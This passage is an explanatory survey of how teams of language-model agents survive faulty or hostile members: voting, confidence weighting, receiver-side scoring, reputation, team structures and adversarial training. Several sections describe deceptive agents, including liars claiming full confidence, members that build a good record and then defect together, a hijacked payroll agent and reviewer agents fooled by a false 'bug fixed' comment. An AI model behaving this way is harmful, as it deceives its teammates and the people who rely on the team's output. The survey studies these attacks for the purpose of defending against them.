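Mixing models often means accepting weaker members. Chen formed all 455 possible trios from 15 models and compared each trio's majority vote with its best member. On average, the vote was 10 points less accurate on a hard test and 2 points less accurate on an easier one, because two weaker members could outvote a strong one.

Diverse teams did better when their members were about equally good. Chen compared three different models of similar accuracy with three answers from the best single model. The correlation between errors was 0.42 for the different models and 0.80 for the repeated answers, so the three models were worth about 1.6 independent votes and the three repeated answers about 1.2. The mixed team was 2.7 points more accurate on average. On mathematics problems, its advantage was smaller and could have been due to chance.

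In the Hanabi experiment, mixing models made up for somewhat weaker members. Individual observers in teams drawn from four Claude models misread 17% of the hinted players, compared with 11% for Opus 5.5. But all three observers in a mixed team misread the same player only 7.5% of the time, compared with 9.0% for copies of Opus. The mixed team is therefore better if one correct observer is enough, but the copies of Opus may be better if each acts alone. Adding GPT-5.4-mini to a team with three of the Claude models gave the same 7.5%, so a second supplier brought no further gain in this experiment.

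Using several suppliers also means more contracts and more companies with access to the payroll data. The company has to adapt its instructions to each model and repeat the joint-failure test whenever a supplier changes its model. In software, writing the extra versions used to be the main expense. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that *N* independent versions cost about *N* times as much as one, but that language models have made each version much cheaper to write. Someone still has to test and maintain every version.

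Using different sources of information may reduce shared errors more than using different models. Beaumaster and Schrater studied forecasting records from thousands of people. Forecasters with the same training shared no more errors than those with different training, after allowing for question difficulty and each person's accuracy. But pairs on the same team, who could see each other's forecasts, were wrong together 15% more often than pairs from different teams. People may have joined teams with others like themselves, so this doesn't prove that sharing forecasts caused the extra errors. It still gives the payroll company a reason to have one agent calculate hours from door records and another from timesheets, with neither seeing the other's total. The company then has to pay for a second set of records and decide what to do when the totals disagree.

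## Getting language-model agents to agree when some are faulty

PBFT relies on honest copies always producing the same result, but honest language-model agents can disagree. Even when they agree, they may word their answers differently, so the voter needs a way to recognise a match. Agents also change their answers. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of three agents that answer a maths problem with 17, 17 and 13. After the agents read one another's reasoning, one corrects its mistake, and 13 becomes the majority answer. A team that stopped after the first round would have given the wrong answer.

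Waiting for every member is also slow. When Ruan and colleagues timed three models on competition mathematics, the fastest took an average of 5.8 seconds per round and the slowest took 370.6. On easier problems, the slowest model varied from round to round, so a designer couldn't avoid the delay by removing one model. Their method stops waiting once enough agents have replied, and accepts an answer only if enough of them support it for several rounds in a row. It cut the average delay by a factor of 1.2 to 20 and kept accuracy within 2.5% of that of existing methods.

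This method covers only crash faults. Its guarantee also assumes that an agent shown several answers will produce one at least as good as the best of them. In one test, a weak model that read a stronger model's reasoning improved from 3% to 54% on competition problems, still below the 70% the stronger model scored alone. A faulty agent can also mislead agents that learn from others, because a language model may believe the arguments it reads. In PBFT, by contrast, a faulty copy can send false values but can't persuade an honest copy to count votes differently.

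### Agreeing on a number

In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) studied whether honest agents could agree on a number when they had no reason to prefer one to another. Each honest agent starts with a random number from 0 to 50. In every round, each agent sends all the others a proposal with a short justification, then votes on whether to stop. The game ends when two-thirds vote to stop, or after 50 rounds. The agents reach valid agreement if all the honest ones then hold the same number and at least one of them started with it.

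In 600 runs without faulty members, the agents reached valid agreement only 41.6% of the time. Agents running Qwen3-14B succeeded in 67.4% of runs, compared with 15.8% for the smaller Qwen3-8B, so today's strongest models may do much better. Success also fell from 46.6% in teams of four to 33.3% in teams of 16. Warning the agents that some members might be malicious lowered the larger model's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%, even though every member was honest.

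Berdoz and colleagues then added between one and four faulty members to eight honest ones running Qwen3-14B. The faulty members tried to prevent agreement while seeming cooperative, but they had to send everyone the same message. Even one faulty member made agreement collapse. The honest agents usually ran out of time without deciding and rarely settled on an invalid number, so the team lost liveness much more often than safety.

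These teams had at most three faulty members, which is within the one-third limit, so a reliable method exists. A team with no faulty members could adopt the first agent's number. Even in a team with faulty members, every agent receives the same list of proposals, so they could all take the middle one and agree after one round, though a faulty agent might have proposed it. The agents failed because they improvised a procedure. Designers can avoid this by having ordinary software count the votes and using language models only for the judgements that need them.

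### Discarding extreme values

Software can also help by filtering what the agents read. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) used an established method that removes the *f* highest and *f* lowest proposals in each round. Suppose four honest agents propose 20, 22, 24 and 26 and a liar proposes 50. With *f* = 1, the filter removes 20 and 50 and leaves 22, 24 and 26. Every number that remains falls within the range of the honest proposals, whatever *f* liars propose.

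In teams with 15 honest agents running a small Llama model, agreement was unreliable even when liars made up well below a third of the team. With the filter, the honest agents agreed in about 100% of trials. When Anand and Pappas set the filter to handle six liars but included none, it raised agreement from 60% to 100% over ten trials. The filter therefore helped even without liars, probably because the numbers left after filtering were closer together. Of these two set-ups, the one with the filter is the better choice however rare failures are.

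The filter kept working even when more than a third of the agents were lying, which is above the limit, but these agents were easy to stop because they pushed towards the ends of the range, where the filter removes values, and had no information about it. Anand and Pappas acknowledge that a lying agent could evade the filter by proposing numbers within the honest agents' range. The method also needs values that software can put in order, and free-text answers have no natural order.

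### Weighting votes by confidence

One way to rank text answers is by how confident each member is. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, proposed a method called CP-WBFT, which works as follows:

1. Each member answers the question and receives a confidence score from 0 to 1. In one version, the member states its own score. In the other, a probe estimates the score from the model's internal activity, using a formula fitted beforehand to answers known to be right or wrong.
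2. Each member compares its score with its neighbours' scores and adopts the answer of a more confident neighbour.
3. The team chooses the answer whose supporters have the highest average confidence. The number of supporters only breaks ties.

The first version takes little compute, because a member can give its answer and its confidence in one model call. The probe requires a set of marked answers for fitting the formula and access to the model's internal activity, which suppliers of closed models rarely give. Both versions assume that higher confidence means an answer is more likely to be right.

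Zheng and colleagues report that the method works when six of seven members are faulty. With the probe, the team chose the right answer to all ten mathematics questions and all ten safety questions on every network tested. When the team used stated confidence instead, it was right on 90–100% of the mathematics questions but only 20–40% of the safety questions, which asked about harmless things in alarming words.

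### Can six out of seven members be faulty?

This result doesn't contradict the one-third limit, which applies when faulty members may do anything. Here the six "faulty" members were weaker models trying to answer correctly. In one mathematics test where members stated their confidence, the seven averaged 70% correct before they communicated, so the six weaker ones must have averaged at least about 65%, even if the strong member was always right.

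The questions also favoured the method, because Zheng and colleagues picked them so that the strong model would do well and the weak one badly. A method that finds the most capable member will excel on such a set. Even if the questions had been chosen at random, ten correct answers out of ten would be weak evidence, because the true error rate could still be as high as 26% (at 95% confidence).

A single deliberate liar can make the version with stated confidence fail. If the liar claims a confidence of 1.0 and the honest members report 0.9, they adopt its answer in the second step. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, tested this with four strong members, two weak ones and one liar. On problems from the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, the strong members' accuracy fell from 78% to 0% after the team communicated on a fully connected network.

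Stated confidence can mislead a team even when no member lies, because models may express high confidence in wrong answers (*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, 2026). The probe is harder to fake if the team's operator runs every model and takes the readings. But a hijacked member that runs on the attacker's machine and reports its own reading can report any number.

A team can survive six faulty members out of seven if it can check answers reliably. Suppose the task is to write a program that passes a trusted set of tests. One honest member that finds a working program is enough, because the others can run the tests without trusting the sender. Surviving *f* faulty members then takes *f* + 1 members, provided the faulty ones can't block honest messages or produce a bad program that passes. The members may still need a way to agree on which valid answer to use. For example, if many staff rotas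 satisfy the rules, a faulty member could send each of the others a different valid one.

### Scoring answers without a leader

Language models can sometimes judge answers that no simple test can check. Jo and Park (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, built DecentLLMs, a system that relies on such judgements. They object to designs in which a leader proposes an answer and the others vote on it. A PBFT team can replace a bad leader fairly easily, but with language models each failed leader may require another slow round of model calls. The team can also accept a mediocre answer. If the leader of a team of seven has the fourth-best answer, the three members with worse answers may support it, and it wins four votes to three.

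DecentLLMs has no leader and divides its members into workers and evaluators:

1. The workers answer the question independently. They send their answers by a method that ensures every evaluator receives the same ones.
2. Each evaluator marks every answer from 0 to 20 on each of five criteria, such as factual accuracy and logical consistency.
3. The evaluators exchange their marks and combine them using the geometric median, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all the sets of marks.
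4. The answer with the highest combined score wins, and each evaluator reports it to the user.

With only one criterion, the geometric median is the ordinary median. If three honest evaluators score an answer 80, 82 and 84 and two dishonest ones score it 0, the average falls to 49 but the median is 80. The system assumes that most workers and most evaluators are honest, that members sign their messages, and that messages arrive within a known time. If each evaluator scores all the answers in one call, ten workers and nine evaluators need 19 model calls.

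DecentLLMs answered 71 of 100 difficult multiple-choice questions correctly. Jo and Park estimated that leader-based designs would have scored 64 if the leader needed two-thirds of the votes and 50 if it needed a simple majority. But they assumed that the leader always proposed the worst answer that could still win the vote, and an ordinary leader would probably do better. Some of the evaluators were much stronger models than the workers, and Jo and Park didn't test whether those models would have scored higher by answering the questions themselves.

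The decision took about 221 seconds regardless of how many members were faulty. In simulated leader-based systems, the delay grew roughly in proportion to the number of faulty members, but the simulation used the worst case, in which faulty leaders always came one after another.

The weak point of DecentLLMs is its evaluators' judgement. In one example, the winning answer was correct and scored 88.2, but a wrong answer scored 83.0 and another correct one only 55.6. Jo and Park tested how many dishonest evaluators the system could tolerate alongside eight honest ones. It still chose a correct answer with six dishonest evaluators, but with seven it chose a faulty worker's answer, even though most evaluators were honest. Lee and colleagues also call the method brittle when evaluators' scores vary widely, and point out that every evaluator must be able to communicate with every worker.

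### Having each receiver judge the answers

Lee and colleagues avoid relying on either a leader or the sender's confidence. In their method, Self-Anchored Consensus (SAC), each member judges the answers it receives:

1. Each member answers the question and scores its own answer from 0 to 1.
2. It sends the answer to its neighbours.
3. Each receiver works through the question itself and scores its neighbours' answers, ignoring any confidence the senders claim.
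4. It discards up to *F* of the lowest-scoring answers, but only those that score below its own.
5. It revises its own answer after reading the rest, and scores the new version. The team then repeats the process from step 2 for a fixed number of rounds.

Unlike the filter for numbers, SAC discards only the lowest-scoring answers, because a high score is supposed to indicate a good answer. A team of *n* members running *T* rounds makes *n*(1 + 2*T*) model calls, so seven members running six rounds make 91 calls, compared with seven for a simple vote.

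SAC assumes that each member has at most *F* faulty neighbours. The network must also have enough links for information to keep spreading after members discard messages. For any two groups with no members in common, at least one group must include a member with at least *F* + 1 neighbours outside it. That member can discard *F* messages and still hear from an outsider, so the two groups can't both cut themselves off and settle on different answers.

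A fully connected team of seven meets this condition for *F* = 3, whereas the one-third limit allows only two faulty members. SAC can tolerate more faulty members because its guarantees are weaker. Its conditions keep information moving between members and limit how low the scores of the remaining answers can be, but they don't guarantee that members agree or that their answers are right. If members share a blind spot, they may all give a wrong answer a high score.

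With one liar claiming full confidence, the majority of honest members was right on 78% of 100 mathematics problems under SAC and 49% under CP-WBFT. In another test, with four honest members running GPT-5.6-sol and three liars, the figures were 93.3% under SAC and 10% under CP-WBFT.

A simple vote would have done even better in the second test. The four honest members, a majority of the seven, all had the right answer to every problem before they communicated. A vote at that point would have been right every time and taken seven model calls instead of 91. Discussion is more useful when some honest members need help. On another set of mathematics problems, SAC raised the accuracy of weak members from 42% to 55% and of strong members from 68% to 72%.

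An overconfident member may still give correct answers low scores and discard them, and so never correct its own mistake. The faulty members in these tests also always sent old answers to unrelated questions, which are much easier to recognise than a plausible mistake in the right calculation.

### What the methods cost when nobody attacks

*Persuasion from Within* (Ju, Sun and colleagues, 2026) provides some figures on how teams perform when every member works as intended, which neither Zheng and colleagues' main tests nor Lee and colleagues' tests show. Ju, Sun and colleagues adapted three of the methods to teams running Qwen3.5-9B and tested them without an attacker. In one task, the agents had to converge on the same number, and in the other, they debated difficult multiple-choice questions.

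| Protection | Teams that agreed on a number | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 68.9% |
| Discarding extreme values | not measured | 68.4% |
| Confidence weighting (CP-WBFT) | 72% | 67.9% |
| Receiver-side scoring (SAC) | 25% | 68.3% |

In the debates, protection reduced accuracy by at most one percentage point, which could be due to chance. In the number task, confidence weighting made agreement much more common, while receiver-side scoring nearly halved the rate of agreement. This is probably because no number is more correct than another, so the receivers' scores contain little useful information. Confidence weighting still gives members someone to follow, even if that member's confidence is meaningless.

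### Members that behave well until it matters

A designer can also weight votes by each member's record, but a faulty member can adapt to this. *MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of ten in which three malicious members earn strong reputations by answering honestly. They then all give the same wrong answer, and their combined weight can outvote the seven correct members.

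MiniRep combines each member's record with an assessment of its current answer, made partly by a small language model. It also limits the total weight of members that run on the same underlying model. On mathematics problems, it scored 66.75% without an attack, compared with 59.25% for the best alternative. Across a range of attacks, it averaged 61.95%, compared with 54.37% for the best alternative. On other tasks, its results without an attack were mixed. MiniRep requires information about which model each member runs on, which is realistic to get inside one company but harder when members come from outside.

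Persuasion remains a problem for methods that filter or weight messages. Ju and colleagues found that an insider trained to argue for wrong answers still greatly reduced accuracy under all three methods in the table. Relying on an agent's good record also doesn't protect the company from the hijacked payroll agent that behaves well until the largest payment, so the company has to check that payment independently.

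## Choosing who passes work to whom

An independent check on the largest payment works only if the checker sees something other than the hijacked agent's figures. That depends on the team's structure, meaning who passes work to whom. In a chain, each member works from what the previous one hands over. In a hierarchy, a lead member assigns work and collects the results. In a flat team, members exchange work directly and no member is in charge.

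Studies have reached opposite conclusions about which structure best survives a failure, partly because they use these labels for different things. A more useful test is to suppose that one member or message fails and check whether later members still get the information they need by another path. Suppose one payroll agent reads the timesheets, another calculates the wages and a third approves the payments. An approver that sees only the wages can't catch a plausible mistake in the calculation, but it can redo the calculation if it also gets the hours directly from the timesheet agent. As with the extra routes between robots, though, this link doesn't help the approver detect that the timesheet agent misread the hours.

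### When a member gives wrong answers

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, compared three structures using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which are now old models. They tested six existing systems, two for each structure, on writing short programs, solving trick arithmetic questions, translating ambiguous sentences and judging chatbot answers. In each run, they made one member faulty, either by rewriting its instructions so that it made subtle mistakes or by intercepting its messages and putting errors into a fifth of the lines. The table shows average scores out of 100.

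| Structure | Every member works | One faulty member | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy | 60.4 | 54.9 | 5.5 |
| Flat | 60.9 | 50.4 | 10.5 |
| Chain | 61.4 | 37.7 | 23.7 |

The paper's abstract gives these losses as percentages, but they are points. Hierarchies lost 9% of their ordinary score, flat teams 17% and chains 39%. Hierarchies scored one point lower than chains ordinarily, but 17 points higher when a member was faulty. Leaving aside any extra model calls, a hierarchy is the better choice if a member is faulty in more than about one task in 18.

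Huang and colleagues credit the agent at the top, which sees several versions of the answer. In one of the hierarchies, two agents debate and a judge decides, so the judge sees a faulty debater's answer alongside a sound one. In the chains, the faulty member was the programmer, and the tester had no other program to compare with the programmer's.

The six systems also differ in their roles, instructions and number of agents, so structure may not explain the whole gap. In a closer comparison, two teams of four answered the arithmetic questions. The team with one leader and three workers saw its score fall from 36% to 30% or 28%, depending on how the researchers introduced the errors. The team whose members all exchanged answers with one another fell from 28% to 20% or 16%. But there were only 50 questions, so the two teams' losses differed by one or two questions.

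The main comparison also favoured hierarchies because the faulty member was always a worker, never the agent that made the final decision. Faults higher up did more damage. In a four-agent hierarchy, the arithmetic score fell from 28 to 20 with a faulty solver, to 14 with a faulty solver and critic, and to 12 with a faulty solver and planner.

In *Corrupting Ties*, Chataigner, Arzaghi and colleagues (2026) measured this weakness in newer models. Teams of five agents made yes-or-no predictions from personal records, such as whether someone earned more than $50,000. The researchers replaced some agents' answers with a stereotyped one, yes for every man and no for every woman. In a star, one central agent exchanges answers with four outer ones. With the model Qwen3-8B, corrupting the centre's opening answer changed about 27% of the outer agents' decisions. The team depended far less on its outer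 agents, since corrupting one, two or three of them changed almost none of the centre's final decisions.

### Adding challengers and an inspector

Huang and colleagues tried two ways to strengthen the weaker structures. They told ordinary members to challenge the work they received, and they added an inspector, an extra agent that intercepts every message and corrects it before passing it on.

A three-agent chain for writing programs scored 76.2 when every member worked. Its score fell to 43.3 when the researchers rewrote the programmer's instructions and to 40.9 when they altered the programmer's messages. Adding both challengers and an inspector raised these scores to 75.0 and 73.8, recovering 96% and 93% of the loss. Without faults, the additions changed the score by at most about three programs out of 164. The chain scored 74.6 with challengers, 76.4 with an inspector and 76.8 with both.

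The main drawbacks of an inspector are extra computing and delay. It makes roughly one extra model call for every message, even when nothing is wrong, and the receiver has to wait for it. Every message also depends on the inspector, which was never the faulty member in these tests. Reviewing agents can also be easy to mislead. In all six systems, a comment saying that a bug had been corrected could get agents to accept code that was still wrong.

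### When a message is lost or damaged

Like the two robots that lost their radio, a team of language-model agents can fail because messages don't get through. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, studied this with fault injection, which means causing a failure at a chosen point and comparing the result with a matching run without the failure. Engineers have long tested computers and networks this way. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a tool that injects faults into agents' messages, model calls and tool calls.

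In more than 29,000 runs, Zhou and colleagues gave teams 100 tasks in online shopping, shop administration, a discussion forum, software repair and office work. They compared three structures:

- In the sequential team, a planner instructs a worker. The worker gathers evidence and passes it to a verifier, which reports to a decision agent.
- The flat team is the same chain with one extra link, from the worker straight to the decision agent.
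- In the hierarchical team, a supervisor instructs one worker, checks the evidence it sends back and decides.

Researchers injected faults into the instructions to the worker, the observations from tools and websites, and the evidence the worker handed off. The faults deleted messages, delayed them past their deadlines, removed part of their content, altered their facts or replaced them with outdated ones. Under these faults, flat teams succeeded in 53.0% of runs, sequential teams in 3.3% and hierarchical teams in 3.2%.

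Nearly all of the flat team's advantage came from cases where the handoff failed. Flat teams' success rate was about 66.5 percentage points higher than the others' when the handoff disappeared, and about 42 points higher when its facts were wrong. For faults in instructions or observations, the difference was under 0.7 points. The extra link starts at the worker, so it can't deliver evidence that the worker never obtained.

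The 53.0% therefore depends heavily on the choice of faults. Five of the six fault conditions in the main experiment affected the handoff, where the flat team had a second path. The scoring also made some failures more likely, because in certain tasks a correct answer counted only if the expected evidence arrived with it.

A worker can have a second path to information without relying on another member. In the shop administration tasks, the worker could look up a table again after losing an observation, and sequential and hierarchical teams still succeeded in 35–76% of the runs with this kind of loss, depending on the model. They never succeeded after a lost handoff, because the worker had already finished looking things up. With one of the models, the worker obtained another table in 82 of the 110 runs with a lost observation. The other 28 runs all failed, while 74 of the 82 succeeded.

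Changing the structure helped much more than changing the model. In the 1,408 cases that Zhou and colleagues ran with all three models and all three structures, switching to the flat structure fixed 19.3–27.0% of failures, while switching models fixed only 0.2–4.5%. A better model can't use evidence that never reaches it, but a model stronger than the three they tested (DeepSeek V4 Flash and two Qwen models) might detect that evidence was missing and request it again, if the workflow allowed that.

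### Failures that raise no alarm

Of 8,335 failures with complete records, 20.7% were silent, meaning the team carried on without any sign of trouble and then failed. No failure was silent when the handoff disappeared or missed its deadline, but 76.2% were silent when part of the handoff's content was missing, because the message still looked normal. In one forum task, the verifier accepted evidence that lacked three required fields.

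In comparable runs, the extra link cut the overall failure rate from about 95% to 32%, but it barely reduced silent failures, which fell from 17.6% of runs to 16.6%. About half of the flat team's remaining failures were silent, compared with less than a fifth in the other two teams. A company that judged its payroll team only by counting alarms could easily overestimate how much the new link had helped.

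To catch such failures, the receiver has to check the evidence and go back to the source if something is missing or inconsistent. In one small set of tests, this raised success from 55.6% to 100% when content was missing. In fault-free runs, fetching fresh evidence only after a failed check took 13–15% fewer web requests than fetching it every time, without lowering the success rate.

This remedy also needs a path that the fault hasn't reached. In another test, the researchers corrupted the handoff in 18 sequential runs. The protected team recovered in all of them, but in none when the researchers also corrupted the replacement evidence. Flat teams still succeeded in all 18 runs through their extra link, until the researchers corrupted that link as well.

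### Why the rankings differ

Hierarchies did best in the study by Huang and colleagues and worst, by a small margin, in the one by Zhou and colleagues. The table shows how much the teams given the same label differed between the studies.

| Label | Example of the arrangement | What else reaches the deciding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, hierarchical | A judge reads two debaters | Another debater's answer |
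| Huang and colleagues, flat | Two agents improve an answer in turn | Nothing |
| Zhou and colleagues, hierarchical | A supervisor directs one worker | Nothing |
| Zhou and colleagues, flat | A chain with a link that skips the verifier | Another copy of the same worker's evidence |

The hierarchy with one worker has a single path for evidence, so it failed about as often as the chain. A judge with two debaters has two sources, although each has only one link to the judge.

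The faults also differed. Huang and colleagues made a member produce wrong content, which a second source can contradict. Zhou and colleagues damaged messages between members that were working correctly, so a second copy from the same worker was enough to fix the problem. If a worker were faulty, the flat team would lose most of its advantage. Conversely, a judge that never heard from one debater could still use the other's answer, but couldn't check it against anything.

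A designer worried about unreliable connections can add a link, which takes few extra resources. To survive an unreliable worker, the team needs another member to do the same work separately, and the deciding agent has to see both results.

### Extra links can spread mistakes

In *ResMAS*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested teams in which each agent had a certain chance of giving a random answer in every round. Teams with more members and more links generally held up better but cost more to run. Among teams with the same numbers of agents and links, how well a team held up still depended on how the links were arranged.

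They measure resilience as the team's average accuracy over all failure rates from 0 to 100%, divided by its accuracy without failures. Like low dependence, high resilience is a poor goal by itself. A team with 40% accuracy at every failure rate has a resilience of 1, while a team whose accuracy falls steadily from 95% to 45% has a resilience of only 0.74.

Links can also carry a plausible mistake to members that would otherwise have avoided it. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, planted one false claim in a team and measured the share of agents that came to repeat or rely on it. That share was 100% in a centralised team, 98% in a decentralised one and 92% in a layered one.

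In experiments by Chataigner and colleagues, by contrast, densely connected teams were the hardest to sway and chains were among the easiest. With Qwen3-8B, corrupting an early agent in a chain changed 25–32% of the next agent's decisions. In a team where each agent heard from three others, corrupting four of the five members changed about 10% of individual decisions and 5% of final ones.

Three features of the dense teams probably helped. Every agent had the complete record, made its own decision before reading anyone else's, and had one vote in the final result. A payroll approver that receives many messages but can't see the timesheets would have much less evidence to check a false claim against.

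### What coordination costs

Dividing a task among agents adds messages and steps even when nothing fails. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) measured this coordination overhead in 260 combinations of model, task and structure, with the same limit on computation for each structure. In the table, a turn is one round of reasoning and response.

| Structure | Average success | Turns per task | Success per token, relative to one agent |
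|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 46.6% | 7.2 | 1 |
| Separate agents, results merged | 37.0% | 11.4 | 0.63 |
| Agents exchange answers | 47.7% | 26.1 | 0.35 |
| Orchestrator directs agents | 46.3% | 27.7 | 0.32 |
| Orchestrator plus direct exchanges | 45.2% | 44.3 | 0.20 |

On average, the most elaborate structure took six times as many turns as a single agent and was slightly less successful, but results varied widely by task. On financial analysis, an orchestrated team succeeded 63.1% of the time and a single agent 34.9%, because several agents could research filings, regulation and operations at once. On planning tasks in Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before, a single agent succeeded 56.8% of the time and the different kinds of team between 17.0% and 34.6%, a relative loss of 39–70%. One agent could look up a recipe, move the material and craft the item in three turns, while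 a team spent effort dividing these small steps among its agents.

The paper also reports that errors grew 17.2-fold in teams of separate agents and 4.4-fold under an orchestrator. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures caused, whereas the corresponding ratio of task failure rates was only about 1.1 to 1.3. The estimates also didn't reliably predict success once the researchers allowed for other factors, so they are weak evidence that an orchestrator filters out mistakes.

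### Where to divide a task

Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain these differences in *When to Use Subagents* by drawing a task as a network, with a line from each step to every later step that needs its result. A line is a bridge edge if removing it would split the network in two. One agent can hand work to another at a bridge edge by passing on a single result. If many lines connect the two agents' steps, the agents have to keep exchanging details.

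Their method, SAIGE, creates a new agent only where it predicts a bridge edge, and agents fetch earlier results when they need them. The table compares it with a single agent and three other ways of organising a team, all using DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

| Task | One agent | Other team methods | SAIGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command-line work | 76.7 | 67.5–71.5 | 75.5 |
| Building a software repository | 48.7 | 41.0–47.4 | 49.2 |
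| Research reports | 51.5 | 48.4–54.4 | 55.2 |
| Everyday tasks | 53.6 | 52.7–65.9 | 71.8 |

The two programming tasks had few bridge edges, and on both of them the other team methods always did worse than one agent. On command-line work, these teams also read 12–31% more tokens than one agent and wrote 50–100% more. Research and everyday tasks were easier to split into separate parts, so most of the teams did better than one agent.

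Kim, Gu and colleagues suggested that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. The gains on research and everyday tasks started from scores above 50, so this threshold doesn't seem to hold for newer models and other kinds of scoring. How a task's steps depend on one another seems to be a better guide to whether a team will help.

Adding agents beyond the natural divisions of a task made results worse. Everyday tasks had an average of 2.8 bridge edges, enough to divide each task into about four parts. Raising SAIGE's limit from four agents to six lowered its score from 71.8 to 64.0 and nearly doubled the tokens it read. But the best team size varies with the work. In the web development tasks of *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents, although total use kept rising as the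 team grew.

A bridge edge is the only path between two parts of a task, so dividing the task there creates just one handoff. If that handoff fails, everything that depends on it stops. Because only one result crosses at that point, the designer can protect it with little extra work by sending a copy by a separate route or storing one where the next agent can fetch it. Dividing a task that has no bridge edges creates many handoffs, and each needs its own protection. It may be better to keep such a task with a single agent and give it a spare that can continue from its saved progress.

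## Training a team against a failing or hostile teammate

A spare agent that can continue from saved progress still needs instructions or training on how to take over. The designer of a language-model team can put this in the instructions, but agents that learn by trial and error have to practise it, which the warehouse follower never did. Designers can therefore make members fail on purpose during training. Some methods use random breakdowns, while worst-case training prepares the team for the most damaging failure in a specified set.

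### Two agents and two buttons

*Coach-Assisted Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Unexpected Crashed Agents* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) shows how overreliance arises between two simulated agents on a 10 × 10 grid. The agents have 20 steps to touch two buttons. They lose a point for each step and earn five for touching a button. Each agent sees only its own position. The researchers trained one pair with QMIX, a widely used MARL method, and the agents learned to take one button each. When the researchers froze one agent, the other touched its own button and then wandered until time ran out. It couldn't see that its partner was stuck, and in training it had never needed to touch the second button.

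A pair trained with breakdowns and a pair trained without them both completed the task when neither agent failed, but only the first pair completed it when one agent froze. Its working agent touched the nearer button and then headed for the other. This habit does not hurt performance when both agents work, because the game ends once the partner has touched the second button.

The question is how often members should fail in training. If breakdowns are rare, the team gets little practice, but if they are common from the start, it may never learn to cooperate at all. Zhao and colleagues leave this to a "coach", a program that sets the crash rate, which is each agent's chance of being out of action for a whole training episode. The coach adjusts the rate by the rule

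new rate = old rate + *ρ* × (target − old rate),

where the target is 1 if the team's last result reached a set standard and 0 if it didn't. With *ρ* = 0.003 and a crash rate of 5%, a good result raises the rate by 0.285 percentage points and a poor one lowers it by 0.015. The rate would stay near 5% only if the team fell short 19 times out of 20, so it climbs for as long as the team is coping. The coach also discards any draw in which the share of crashed agents exceeds the current rate.

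Zhao and colleagues tested this on battles in the computer game StarCraft II, where each agent controlled one unit. Crashed units acted at random instead of stopping, so these were mild Byzantine faults rather than crash faults. The table shows the percentage of battles won.

| Battle | 1% crash rate: QMIX | 1%: with coach | 10% crash rate: QMIX | 10%: with coach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 Stalkers against 5 Zealots | 67.0 | 88.6 | 56.9 | 79.2 |
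| 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots against the same | 85.3 | 88.0 | 43.6 | 51.7 |
| 8 Marines against 5 Zealots | 94.1 | 94.2 | 71.6 | 81.1 |
| 8 Stalkers against 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots | 88.6 | 93.9 | 68.6 | 71.3 |

The 1% columns are close to ordinary performance, because at that rate a team of three has a crashed member in only 3% of battles and a team of eight in 8%. In the first battle, the coach must have improved ordinary performance as well. Even if the QMIX team lost every battle in which a member crashed, it won only about 69% of the rest, while the coached team won at least 88%. (The QMIX results varied widely between training runs, so the true gap could be quite different.)

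Zhao and colleagues suggest that once a learning algorithm finds a simple strategy that wins, little in its training pushes it to search for others. Eight Stalkers can win by attacking continuously, as long as enough of them are working. The coached team learned to split up, with some units luring the Zealots away while the rest destroyed the enemy Stalkers.

A cruder schedule, with a constant crash rate of 10% in training, did lower ordinary performance. The team of eight Marines trained this way won 90.0% of battles at a 1% crash rate, 4.1 percentage points less than the QMIX team. At a 10% crash rate it won 78.0%, 6.4 points more than the QMIX team.

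### Preparing for the most damaging teammate

Random breakdowns don't prepare a team for a hijacked member that chooses its moment. In worst-case training, the designer looks for the team policy *π* that achieves

max over *π* of min over *B* and *σ* of the expected return,

where *B* is any subset of at most *f* members and *σ* is any policy that those members might follow instead of *π*. The return is the total reward the team collects. The working members don't know *B*, so they need a single policy that holds up whichever subset turns against them.

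Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game*, proved that there is always a most damaging *σ* if the rest of the team keeps its policy fixed. The other members are then part of the attacker's environment, so the attacker faces an ordinary learning problem in which it gains whatever the team loses. A designer can therefore train an attacker by reinforcement learning, train the team against it, and repeat.

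The difficulty is choosing which members to turn hostile. In 2019, the M3DDPG method trained each agent as if all the others would slightly change their actions together to do the most harm. Li and colleagues object that this makes agents too cautious, since an attacker is unlikely to control everyone else. Suppose a warehouse robot can carry small boxes alone for 3 points or wait for a partner to help with a heavy shelf for 10, but earns nothing if it waits and the partner never helps. A robot that assumes its partner is hostile will always carry boxes. It gives up 7 points on every ordinary job to gain 3 on each job where the partner is hostile, so this is worthwhile only if the partner is hostile on more than 70% of jobs.

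Preparing separately for each possible subset of hostile members is thorough but soon becomes impossible as the team grows. Each member is either hostile or not, so a team of *N* has 2^*N* patterns, which is 16 for a team of four and more than a billion for a team of 30. Even if at most three of the 30 members are hostile, there are 4,526 patterns, and each may need its own attacker.

Later methods tried only some of the possibilities. In 2020 and 2021, researchers trained teams whose hostile members could vary. In 2023, ROMANCE evolved a varied population of attackers, while ERNIE trained agents not to change their behaviour much when their observations changed slightly. Li and colleagues saw a further weakness in methods that treat any member as a possible enemy. These methods produce a compromise based on how likely each pattern of enemies was at the start, and the agents don't adjust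 it when a teammate begins to behave strangely.

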